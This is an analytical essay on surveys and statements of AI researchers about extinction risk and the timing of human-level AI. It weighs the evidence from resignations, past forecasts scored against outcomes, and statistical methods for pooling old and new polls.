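Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation in seven posts on 8 September 2026. He wrote that the people who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that the posts received 169 million views within days, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's posts received when he resigned from OpenAI.

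Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected posts by researchers who responded in the following 72 hours. Hubinger gave his figure of more than 10% and added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Anna Wang, also at Anthropic, said Coxon's concern was common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI didn't know what probability to give literal extinction, but thought humanity would need a lot of luck. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had put the risk at 10% or more in Palisade Research's interviews, and called that level of risk "ridiculously high". He drew wider attention later that month, when The Jerusalem Post ran a Reuters story quoting him, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

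These statements show that some people at the leading companies are very worried. They are much weaker evidence that those people have become more worried, because neither Hubinger nor Nanda compared his figure with an earlier one, and Coxon gave no probability. The clearest sign of change is Hubinger's remark, quoted by International Business Times, that AI is speeding up its own development "faster than we thought". That remark is about timing, and he considers the extinction risk from present chatbots low.

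The sudden burst of statements mostly reflects a greater willingness to speak. Nothing about AI itself changed on 8 September, but by then a colleague had said something alarming to an enormous audience, and agreeing with him was easier than going first. Some had spoken up earlier. The Los Angeles Times notes that employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including co-founders, had signed an open letter in July asking the US government to coordinate a global slowdown.

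### Private fear or public marketing

If Coxon is right that executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than in the press, their public statements understate their concern. Public statements by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, offer a partial test. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, thezvi complained that Amodei played down catastrophic risk and hardly mentioned alignment in a long interview in February 2026. In September, according to paddo, Amodei responded to Coxon, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

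That fits Coxon's claim, but an interview also depends on what the interviewer asks, and Amodei could have grown more worried in those seven months. He hasn't hidden his concern either. International Business Times gives his public estimate of the chance of a civilizational catastrophe as 10–25%. The same report quotes another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, who wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This supports Coxon, though it is one insider's impression of his colleagues. Coxon also wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't deeply absorbed what was at stake, so he wasn't claiming that everyone shares the fear.

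Others suspect the opposite, that warnings serve the companies. The Los Angeles Times mentions cynics who think the biggest firms stress the dangers to attract regulation that would keep out new competitors. Talk of world-ending power can also make a product sound valuable, and Coxon resigned shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. If the cynics are right, public statements overstate concern.

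Coxon doesn't fit this theory well. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, and had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. He still owns shares in OpenAI, so he isn't entirely disinterested, but his posts criticized both companies. He also said that he was worried about what competition would lead Anthropic to do, but that he hadn't seen it compromise on safety so far. Someone exaggerating for effect would probably have left out that concession.

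Employees who stay have given up less than those who leave. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote, in a post Zeteo reproduces, that he would give up his equity for a 1% better chance of humanity surviving, and that he and his colleagues were expressing real fear, not marketing. He is probably sincere, but no one has offered him that trade. The people Palisade interviewed said that AI companies celebrate employees who build new models more than those who urge caution. If so, warning about AI does little for an employee's career, even if it helps the company.

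Companies that sell shares also have a legal reason to warn of risks. They routinely list everything that could go wrong, because investors may sue over a risk they left out. Anthropic, for example, planned to caution investors about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Kennedy (2026) observes in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* that buyers of the shares can't complain that Amodei didn't warn them. Such a warning is therefore poor evidence that anyone at the company does or doesn't believe in the risk.

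Researchers could measure the gap between private and public views with a technique called randomized response. Each employee secretly flips a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell what an individual "yes" means, but if *π* is the share who truly hold the view, the expected share of "yes" answers is

*0.5 + 0.5π*

If 65% answer "yes", then *π* is 30%. The organizers could compare that figure with the share of employees who express the same view under their own names. Until somebody does this, Coxon's claim is plausible for some senior people, but nobody knows how many.

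### How quickly a statement loses weight

Suppose that a researcher who holds a view this year still holds it next year with probability *r*. After *n* years the chance that she has kept it throughout is *rⁿ*. If she has reconsidered, our best guess about her is whatever similar experts now think. If a share *q* of them hold the view, then

*P(she holds it now) = rⁿ + (1 − rⁿ) × q*

In Bayesian terms, *q* is the prior (the probability we would give if she had never said anything), and her old statement is the evidence.

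With *r* = 0.9 and *n* = 10, the old statement has a weight of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Suppose she said in 2016 that the chance of an extinction-level outcome was below 10%. In the 2024 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), 49% of respondents gave less than 10%. With *q* = 0.49, the chance that she still thinks so is 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.49, or about 67%. Her statement raises our estimate from 49% to 67%, which roughly doubles the odds. That is useful evidence, but far from enough to write that she "believes" the risk is below 10%.

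The formula assumes that she was sincere and that we quoted her correctly. If there is only an 80% chance that both are true, the weight falls from 35% to 28%, and the probability falls to about 63%. If she was answering a different question, such as one about only the next ten years, the weight may be close to zero even if the statement is recent.

The hard part is choosing *r*. Panels provide a starting point. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), about 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast of AI's impact after nine months. If all the others had really changed their minds, *r* would be 0.74 to the power 12/9, or about 0.67. But some of them must have given a different answer for no particular reason, as Christiano says he does from one day to the next. Let *a* be the share of people who would give the same answer if asked again immediately. Then the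 expected agreement after *n* years is roughly

*agreement = a × rⁿ*

If *a* were 85%, *r* would be about 0.83. A panel could estimate both numbers by asking some people again after a week and others after a year. The result would still depend on the view, since "AI could be dangerous" should last much longer than "human-level AI will arrive in 2045". The records of Hinton and Christiano suggest that *r* should be considerably lower for a date than for an argument.

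A constant *r* also leaves out the effect of major events. Suppose people keep a view with probability 0.95 in an ordinary year but only 0.5 in the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By late 2026, after three ordinary years, a statement from late 2023 has a weight of 0.95³, or 86%. A statement from just before the release is only one year older, but its weight is 43%. Whether someone spoke before or after a major event can matter more than how many years ago they spoke.

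*r* drops after such an event because many people get the same surprising evidence together, and because the event prompts them to reconsider a question they had left alone for years. The second half of 2026 may be another such period. In November Christiano said two developments from the previous two months had greatly changed his view of how quickly AI could advance. One was AI's performance on research in mathematics and computer science, and the other was a report by Anthropic and the evaluator METR, which he read as showing that the pace of progress had about doubled. Forecasts that researchers who follow the field that closely made in the spring of 2026 may already differ from what they now believe.

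People also differ in how readily they change their minds. If half of all researchers have an *r* of 0.99 and the other half 0.8, then after ten years about 90% of the first half and 11% of the second will have kept their view, or 51% overall. Using the average *r* of 0.895 would give only 33%. So a model with a single *r* understates how informative very old statements are, because it doesn't account for researchers who rarely change their minds.

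Each time someone restates a view, *n* resets to zero, and a person who has restated it through several major events probably has a high *r*. This is why LeCun's statements from 2023 are a better guide to his present opinion than Christiano's from the same year are to his.

### Converts make news

Press coverage would give a badly distorted estimate of *r*. Hinton's change of mind made headlines around the world, but news outlets don't run stories about professors whose views haven't changed since 2016.

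Suppose that among 100 prominent researchers, ten have become more worried, ten less worried, and 80 haven't changed, so average concern is about the same as before. Journalists quote six of the ten who became more worried, but only one in twenty of the others, or four or five people. More than half of the researchers quoted would then be people who had become more worried, and a reader would conclude that the field was shifting dramatically. Zeteo's list of nine alarmed experts is an extreme case, since experts had to agree with Coxon to be on it.

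Documented shifts toward optimism are hard to find. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Success without Dignity?* (2026), Nathan Labenz, a podcaster who follows AI closely but is not a researcher, expects powerful AI much sooner than he used to, yet has become slightly more optimistic that it will turn out well. When reporters describe people changing their minds, the change is usually toward greater worry. The Los Angeles Times, for example, recalls that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did more than anybody to popularize the idea of AI risk, at first believed that advanced AI would be friendly.

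Some people do become less worried about AI. When everyone is asked the same questions over time, some answers fall. In LEAP, large decreases in forecasts of AI's impact were only somewhat rarer than large increases. Those forecasts concern impact rather than danger, but they are far more balanced than the changes of mind reported in the news, which are mostly toward more worry. People who become less worried have little reason to announce it, and a safety researcher who becomes less worried may move to other work.

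Open letters have a related problem, because a signature shows only that a person agreed with a text enough to sign it on a particular date. Hinton didn't sign the call for a pause in March 2023, while he was still at Google, but he signed the statement on extinction that May, so the missing signature wasn't good evidence that he was unconcerned. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus signed the call for a pause, but according to Antena 3 he sees no credible scenario in which humanity dies out in the near term, though he thinks AI could worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation. People also don't take their names off a letter when they change their minds, so a list of signatories can grow even while the people on it are losing interest.

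## How the older forecasts turned out

The advantage of an old forecast is that people can check it. The researchers who answered the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in December 2024 gave 2042 as the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and nobody knows yet whether they were right. But the 2016 respondents also forecast when AI would be able to do 32 narrower tasks, such as writing a school essay, and many of those dates have passed. AI Impacts recruits respondents in much the same way each time, so the errors in the 2016 forecasts are some guide to the errors in the latest ones.

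The HLMI forecasts may be hard to score even once the predicted dates arrive. Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker, points out that such forecasts rarely define the required ability precisely, so different people may have been forecasting very different things.

### Half a century of predictions

AI forecasts had a poor reputation long before ESPAI. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to 1950. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts and older predictions that had already failed.

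Katja Grace later found that the comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The compilers also used whatever published predictions they could find, so people who made bold claims were probably over-represented. The study still shows that many people predicted human-level AI too early, but it doesn't show that experts know no more than anyone else.

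In ESPAI, the forecast time until HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in the latest survey. The latest figure is within the familiar range of 15 to 25 years, but the forecast would have stayed constant if the field always put AI the same number of years away.

### Eight tasks

In ESPAI, a task is "feasible" when one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. A demonstration can therefore come up to a year after a task becomes feasible, or much later if no lab tries. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore, 2023) took this delay into account when comparing the forecasts with what AI had achieved by February 2023.

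The eight tasks below cover language, code, mathematics, games and robotics, and most have outcomes that are fairly easy to date. Researchers expected two of them too early. The tasks aren't a random sample, so the proportion of early and late forecasts among them means little.

| Task | 50% date, 2016 | Change in wait, 2022 to 2023 | 50% date, 2023 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at new Angry Birds levels | 2019 | −0.2 years | 2033 or earlier | Unmet in February 2023 |
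| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | −0.7 years | 2033 or earlier | Unmet in February 2023 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | −2.5 years | 2033 or earlier | Met by February 2023 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | −1.2 years | 2033 or earlier | Met in 2022 or 2023, with ChatGPT and GPT-4 |
| Beat the best Go players after no more practice games than they have had | 2034 | −1.6 years | 2033 or earlier | Unmet in February 2023, not yet due |
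| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | −2.9 years | 2033 or earlier | Met in 2025 |
| Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2060 | +0.1 years | 2045 | Proofs of this standard in 2026 |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | not asked | not asked | 2050 | Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 |

The 2016 dates come from the waits in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, and the later figures come from a paper by Grace and colleagues. That paper plots the 2022 task dates without listing them, so the table gives the change in the average wait among respondents who named years, excluding the most extreme answers. None of the seven changes is statistically significant. The paper lists the few 2023 waits longer than ten years. For the other tasks, the 50% date was 2033 at the latest.

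For the Go task, ESPAI asks when a machine will win after training on no more games than a person has played. AlphaGo had already beaten the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, two months before the survey, but it had probably played a hundred million games against itself, compared with about 50,000 in Lee's life.

The largest errors are in mathematics. The ESPAI task closest to the International Mathematical Olympiad is the Putnam, a contest for university students. In 2016, researchers expected AI to take 34 years, until 2050, to match the best Putnam entrants. In November 2025, about nine and a half years after the survey, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best student had scored 90.

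In 2023 researchers gave 2050 as the date when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar award. The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about prime numbers, came three years after they answered. ESPAI's wording requires AI to solve the problem "without more input from humans", so on a strict reading, whether the proof counts depends on how much people contributed. The theorem task also requires AI to come up with the theorems as well as prove them. Even if AI hasn't yet met either requirement, it would be surprising if it took until the 2040s to do so.

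Researchers didn't correct their theorem forecast after ChatGPT was released. Among people who named years, the expected wait for HLMI fell by about 12 years between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The expected wait for publishable theorems stayed the same, even though this turned out to be the task on which their forecasts lagged furthest behind actual progress.

Assuming the chance of success was the same each year, the 2016 forecast for the Putnam still implied about an 18% chance of success within nine and a half years. The forecast for publishable theorems implied about a 15% chance by 2026, and the one for a famous problem about 8%. Together, the three results would be very unlikely if they were independent, but they mostly reflect one surprise, that AI became good at mathematics much sooner than expected.

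Forecasts that were too late can also be identified sooner than those that were too early. If AI can already do a task in 2026 that was forecast for 2050, the forecast was too late, but we can't know that a 2050 forecast was too early until 2050 has passed. A list of long-range forecasts with known outcomes will therefore contain only the ones that were too late. A fair test has to score every forecast in a set at the same time, including those for tasks AI hasn't yet done.

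### Scoring all 32 tasks

Levermore's review used the median answers of the people who had named years in 2016 to estimate how many of the 32 tasks they had expected AI to achieve by early 2023. The estimate was about nine. Levermore counted ten as met, with a plausible range of 7 to 15, because whether some tasks have been met is a matter of judgment and companies may have achieved others in private.

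To score the individual forecasts, Levermore used the Brier score, the average squared gap between each probability *pᵢ* and the outcome *oᵢ*, which is 1 if the task was met and 0 if it wasn't:

*Brier score = Σ(pᵢ − oᵢ)² / N*

The researchers' forecasts scored 0.21, where zero is perfect and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. (An early version of the review gave 0.19, before Levermore changed the verdict on two tasks.) They would have scored worse if they had expected every task to take one and a half times as long (0.26) or two thirds as long (0.29). So in early 2023 there was little sign that researchers in general had overestimated or underestimated the speed of progress.

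The researchers were less good at predicting which tasks would come first. Ten of 32 tasks is 31%, and a forecaster who gave every task that chance would have scored 0.31 × 0.69, or about 0.21, the same as the researchers. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because nobody in 2016 knew the total would be ten, and Levermore's method of rounding probabilities down also made their score somewhat worse. They did have some sense of the order, since shuffling their forecasts among the tasks gave a worse score. But text and code advanced faster than they expected, and games and robotics more slowly.

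Scott Alexander's essay *Through a glass darkly* (2023) was similarly positive about the 2016 survey but called the 2022 round unreliable, because respondents often misjudged milestones that AI had already reached. This is partly due to the survey's method. AI Impacts keeps all the old tasks in the questionnaire, even those it thinks AI can already do, and the probability curves it fits start at zero on the day of the survey, so the combined date for an achieved task is always in the future. In 2016, for example, researchers expected AI to be able to win the World Series of Poker in about 2020. The program Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019, but any later round still had to produce a future date for poker.

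Grace and colleagues compared 18 task forecasts with those from 2016 and found that 15 had moved later. Some may have moved only because AI had already done the tasks, so the shift doesn't necessarily show growing pessimism about AI progress. The survey method isn't the whole explanation, though. Respondents who knew that a system could already do a task could have forecast a wait of a few months, and many evidently didn't. Researchers who specialize in one part of AI may not know what the best systems in another part can do.

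### Forecasts overtaken within months

Forecasts from newer surveys with short-range questions can be checked much sooner. In November and December 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% of one recent set.

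A reader of that report pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems, so the new model had added only two to the total. The objection is sound as far as ability is concerned, because a model that could really solve 14% of such problems would still get five or more out of 15 right about one time in twenty. It doesn't make the forecast more accurate, though, because the forecast was for the best accuracy on the benchmark, which will be at least 33%.

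The institute had earlier found that experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on three other benchmarks, which test mathematics, general knowledge and the reading of long texts. The experts in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) may also have underestimated progress. They gave even odds that models would solve 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, by 2027. At the end of 2025 the best score on FrontierMath was already about 41%, up from 2% a year earlier, although the two figures may not cover the same problems.

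LEAP also collected forecasts of task length for the end of 2026. METR measures a "time horizon", the length of software task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes at a given success rate. For 80% success, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put it at 30 minutes. It had reached 1.5 hours when LEAP's survey opened on April 20, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3.

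METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, gives up to 27 hours for public models. That figure is for 50% success on a newer and harder set of tasks, so it can't settle the forecast. The rate of growth is more useful. To get from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in the eight months or so that remained, the horizon had to double every

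*8.4 ÷ log₂(3.4 / 1.5) ≈ 7 months*

METR found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. If the 80% horizon grew at that rate too, it would reach about 7.5 hours by the end of December, more than twice what any of the three groups expected. The median expert gave models a 50% chance of reaching an 8-hour horizon by 2030, but on the same trend they would reach it in January 2027. Some panelists had less information than others because METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on May 8, after many may have answered.

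### When forecasters were about right

People do not always underestimate AI. At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast a set of measures for the end of 2025, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
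|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
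| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The typical forecaster's benchmark predictions were too high once, clearly too low twice and almost exactly right twice. The success with FrontierMath is less impressive because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The model raised the best score from 2% to 24%, so people who answered after that had much less to predict.

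The forecasters predicted test scores more accurately than revenue or public concern about technology, and revenue was their biggest miss. The starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but Epoch AI calculates that this explains only part of the error. With the right starting figure of about $6.4 billion, someone who expected revenue to triple would have predicted $19.2 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold. The forecasters also expected the share of Americans who see technology as the country's main problem to grow about fivefold, and it rose by only about half.

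These 421 people were very unlike a cross-section of AI researchers. AI Digest recruited them mostly through social media and its newsletter, most of those with experience in AI had five years of it or less, and half expected HLMI by 2030. There is little evidence that their short timelines made them more accurate. Within the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher scores than the others and were slightly less accurate, though chance could explain the difference. LEAP's experts, who expect slower progress, have forecast too low on several benchmarks, but the two groups can't be compared directly because they answered different questions at different times.

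### From tasks to high-level machine intelligence

If we correct the 2016 forecast for HLMI using the errors in forecasts for individual tasks, the result depends mostly on which tasks we pick. AI reached the Putnam milestone in about 28% of the expected time. Applying that ratio to the 45 years forecast for HLMI gives 13 years, which would put it in 2029. Levermore's scores for all 32 tasks suggest no correction, which would leave it at 2061.

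HLMI also covers every task, so it arrives only with the slowest one:

*HLMI date = the latest of all the task dates*

If work consisted only of writing Python code, taking the Putnam math competition and doing laundry, HLMI would arrive once AI could do all three. In 2016, researchers' forecasts for these tasks were 2024, 2050 and 2022 respectively, so a consistent forecaster would have put HLMI at 2050. AI has now passed the Putnam, so the date depends on laundry, which researchers had expected first. If the forecast for one task is 25 years too late, HLMI may still arrive much less than 25 years early, because another task may prove harder than expected.

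However, of all the tasks in the 2016 survey, proving research-level theorems had the latest date, 2060, a year before the date for HLMI. If researchers expected this to be one of the last things machines would learn, its early arrival removes one of their main reasons for expecting a long wait. Skill at mathematics and code may also help AI companies build better systems, including better robots. I therefore think the errors suggest that the older surveys' dates for desk work were too late, but they are much weaker evidence about physical work.

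How far a result should move someone also depends on how well it separates the possibilities:

*new odds of early HLMI = old odds × P(result if HLMI is early) / P(result if HLMI is late)*

Suppose a researcher gave early HLMI a 25% chance. If she thought a Putnam victory by 2025 had a 40% chance if HLMI comes early and a 15% chance if it comes late, her estimate should rise to about 47% after the victory. If she thought the victory was equally likely in both cases, her estimate should stay at 25%.

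Many people who expect a long wait are closer to that last position. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, a forecaster who expects a short wait, with Ege Erdil, who has argued that it will last decades. They can expect similar benchmark scores and still disagree, because Erdil trusts benchmarks less as a measure of progress towards HLMI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives some reasons for caution about METR's tasks, which leave out the incomplete information, limited resources and coordination of real software work. Fast progress on such tests is evidence for earlier HLMI, but someone who already expected that progress has less reason to revise their forecast.

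### Why the scores say so little about extinction

None of these results tests a forecast of extinction directly. If the risk of extinction is the same every year, a researcher who puts it at 1% over the next 100 years would have given humanity a 99.97% chance of surviving from 2023 to 2026, and one who puts it at 25% would have given a 99.1% chance. Those chances are nearly equal, so humanity's survival barely favors either forecast.

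Task forecasts could matter indirectly, through the date at which dangerous AI arrives. If only HLMI could cause such a catastrophe, then

*risk within 100 years = P(HLMI within 100 years) × P(catastrophe if HLMI arrives)*

The 2023 answers already implied at least an 80% chance of HLMI within 100 years. Certainty that it would arrive by then would therefore multiply the risk by at most 1.25 (1 ÷ 0.8), raising the average answer to ESPAI's 100-year question from 14.4% to no more than 18%. The general question has no deadline, so an earlier arrival matters there only if it makes AI more dangerous, and a Putnam score can't test that.

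The AI Digest survey included some questions more directly related to danger. One asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of how much its models could help people create biological, chemical or nuclear threats from "medium" to "high" during 2025. The median forecaster gave this a 30% chance, and it happened. Epoch AI thinks many forecasters underestimated how much a model could help someone with only basic training. But the rating only covers what a model could help a person do. A forecaster's record on benchmarks is little evidence of how well they can predict whether anyone will do it or whether the damage could be contained.

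## How much weight an older survey should get

The main evidence of what AI researchers think in December 2026 is one large survey from two years ago and some small polls from recent months. The large survey still deserves weight because its sample is good, but it shouldn't be treated as current after two eventful years. How much weight it should get depends on how quickly opinion changes and how reliable the newer polls are, and both can be roughly estimated.

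### Date the answers, not the publication

A survey's age is the time since people answered it. The publication date can be a very poor substitute.

| Survey | When people answered | A later date readers may see | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | November 2012 to May 2013 | August 2025, on the preprint server arXiv | 2040 |
| ESPAI, third round | October 2023 | October 2025, in a journal | 2047 |
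| ESPAI, fourth round | December 2024 | September 2026, first publication | 2042 |

Sorting these surveys by the dates in the third column puts the first two sets of answers side by side, although they were given more than ten years apart and rest on different definitions. Researchers would seem to have moved their forecasts for human-level AI seven years later and then five years earlier, all within 13 months. This mistake is easy to make from a reference list. Sarma and colleagues, for example, cite the October 2023 answers as a 2025 publication.

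The delay can also leave readers without recent data. In July 2025, AlexChalk posted *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) on a forum, asking for surveys from 2024 or 2025 because the ones AlexChalk knew were a few years old. One was *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), whose respondents had answered in 2019. Grace replied that the results of the 2024 round should be out soon, but AI Impacts took another 14 months to publish them.

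When fieldwork lasts for weeks, an analyst also has to choose a single date for the survey. *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign* (Jackman, 2005) uses the midpoint, which works unless something important happens partway through. For example, OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, during AI Digest's survey. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, o3 had already beaten the median FrontierMath forecast of earlier respondents, and later respondents gave much higher forecasts. AI Impacts was surveying researchers that same month, so its early and late respondents may also have had different information. An analyst with the raw answers should split such a survey at the event and treat it as two.

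### A model from election polling

Jackman, a political scientist, wanted to track support for Australia's governing Coalition before the 2004 election. He had 66 polls from five organizations, and their results varied more than the results of 22 elections over half a century. Differences between organizations accounted for 41% of the variation in the polls, because each organization had its own house effect, a lasting tilt caused by its sample and methods.

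His model also fits surveys of AI researchers:

*result = current opinion + drift since fieldwork + house effect + sampling error*

Drift here means opinion at the time of fieldwork minus opinion now. If concern has risen since a survey, its drift is negative.

Suppose that each of the three errors is zero on average. Let *s²* be the variance of the sampling error, and *h²* the variance of the house effect, which describes how far surveys of this kind tend to be from the population of interest. Let *q* be the variance that one year of drift adds, and Δ*t* the number of years since fieldwork. Jackman treats drift as a random walk, in which each period's movement is independent of the last. The variances of independent movements add up, so after Δ*t* years the drift has a variance of *q*Δ*t*. If drift, house effect and sampling error are also independent of one another, the survey's total error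 variance is

*V = s² + h² + qΔt*

Now take two surveys with independent errors, and give the first a share *w* of the weight and the second the rest. The variance of their weighted average is

*w²V₁ + (1 − w)²V₂*

This is smallest when *w* = *V₂* / (*V₁* + *V₂*), which is the same as giving each survey a weight of

*1 / V = 1 / (s² + h² + qΔt)*

The assumption that the surveys' errors are independent often fails. Two surveys by the same organization share a house effect, so averaging them doesn't reduce it. Two old surveys also share the error from any drift after the later one. The 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI both miss everything that has changed since October 2023, so adding up their separate weights would make the pair look more informative than it is. Jackman avoids the problem with shared drift by estimating opinion day by day and updating the estimate whenever a poll arrives.

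### Seventy-seven percent or forty-six

Suppose a large survey from two years ago put some probability at 20%, and a small new poll puts it at 40%. The variances below are invented and use the natural log-odds scale, where going from 1% to 2% is about as big a change as going from 10% to 18%.

| Survey | *s²* | *h²* | *q*Δ*t* | Total | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, if *q* = 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 77% |
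| New | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.30 | 23% |
| Old, if *q* = 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 46% |
| New | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.30 | 54% |

The combined estimate is about 24% with slow drift and about 30% with fast drift. The two surveys get equal weight when *q* is 0.125. The old survey gets at least half the weight until it is 12.5 years old if *q* is 0.02, but only until it is 20 months old if *q* is 0.15.

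The new poll's main weakness in this example is its house effect. An *h²* of 0.25 means that the odds reported by such polls are typically too high or too low by a factor of about 1.6. Questioning ten times as many people would have cut *s²* from 0.05 to 0.005, but with slow drift it would have raised the poll's share of the weight only from 23% to 26%.

House effects can be much larger than this. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the audience's average estimate was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers in 2023. That gap is about 1.7 on the log-odds scale. If nearly all of it comes from who attended and how the question was worded, *h²* for such an audience is about 2.8. Weighted against the old survey in the example, and assuming slow drift, the poll would get 3% of the weight, even though people answered it as recently as March 2026.

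### No election day

Jackman could measure house effects because an election followed the polls. The Coalition won 52.7% of the vote after preferences, and he required the model's estimate of opinion to end at that figure. He found that one organization's online poll had understated Coalition support by 5.7 points and another's mostly face-to-face poll by 4.9. Without such a constraint, he warns, "the model unravels". If opinion were five points lower than estimated and every house effect five points higher, every poll result would be the same, so we couldn't tell from the polls alone which was true.

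Surveys of AI researchers have no such anchor. One alternative is to assume that the surveys are right on average, as Jackman did in a version written before the election. The result showed that the five polling organizations had understated Coalition support by an average of 2.8 points. When biases run in the same direction, pooling only makes people more confident in a wrong number. If worried researchers are more willing to answer any survey about the future of AI, every survey in the pool will overstate concern, and adding more won't help. Pooling is therefore more useful for tracking changes in researchers' opinions than for establishing what those opinions are. A small random sample in which nearly everyone replied could serve as an anchor, but nobody has carried one out.

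House effects can also change. Free Range Stats' *Time-varying house effects in New Zealand political polls* (2017) lets one pollster's house effect change when the pollster began including an online sample. ESPAI had a similar break in 2023, when AI Impacts went from two publication venues to six. Treating the later rounds as a new house would normally rule out comparing them with the earlier ones, because any difference could come from a change in either opinion or house effect. But authors from the old and new venues gave similar answers in 2023, so the break is probably small.

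### How fast opinion drifts

An analyst can estimate *q* from a survey that the same organization repeats with the same questions. The house effect cancels out in the difference between two results, *y₁* and *y₂*, and what remains is drift and sampling error. So if Δ*t* is now the time between the two rounds,

*q ≈ [(y₂ − y₁)² − s₁² − s₂²] / Δt*

The 50% date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved by 1, 13 and 5 years between successive ESPAI rounds. If we ignore sampling error, the three intervals give values for *q* of roughly 0.2, 130 and 20 squared years per year. Dividing the sum of the squared movements by the total time gives about 23, and averaging the three values gives about 50. Both methods would be right on average if *q* were constant, so the gap between them shows how little three intervals can establish. The two estimates correspond to the forecast date typically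 moving by five to seven years over a single year.

The estimates for risk are very different. The mean answer to the general extinction question rose by 0.5 percentage points from 2022 to 2023 and by 2.1 points in the next round. After subtracting sampling error, the first interval gives a negative *q*, which only means that the answers changed less than they usually would by chance alone. The second gives about 2.8, or a typical drift of 1.7 points a year. Together, the two intervals give a value close to zero.

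Old answers about risk therefore seem to stay useful longer than old answers about dates. Over two years, the mean extinction estimate would typically drift by at most about 2.4 points, but the HLMI date would drift by seven to ten years. In 2023, changing the wording of the extinction question moved the mean by up to five points. So the December 2024 round could easily be a better guide to the answers ESPAI would get today than a new survey with different wording.

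These estimates may still be too low for the present. A random walk moves by similar amounts each year, whereas researchers' timelines hardly moved for six years and then jumped. AI has also advanced faster since 2024 than many experts forecast. An analyst could use a small *q* for quiet periods and a large *q* for eventful ones, but would have to decide which years were eventful without looking at the survey answers, because otherwise the model would fit any pattern of answers.

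A panel could provide much better estimates of drift. The one described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* surveys experts every month, so repeating a few questions each quarter would give eight measurements in two years, compared with ESPAI's three in eight years.

### The Cybernews poll

The outlet Cybernews ran the most recent poll of AI researchers online from October 1 to 9, 2026. Playtech reports that 39.2% of the 103 respondents wanted to slow frontier AI development and another 15.7% wanted to suspend it temporarily. The total, 54.9%, is the "more than half" in Sandle's November article. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* covers the same poll, so the three reports are one piece of evidence.

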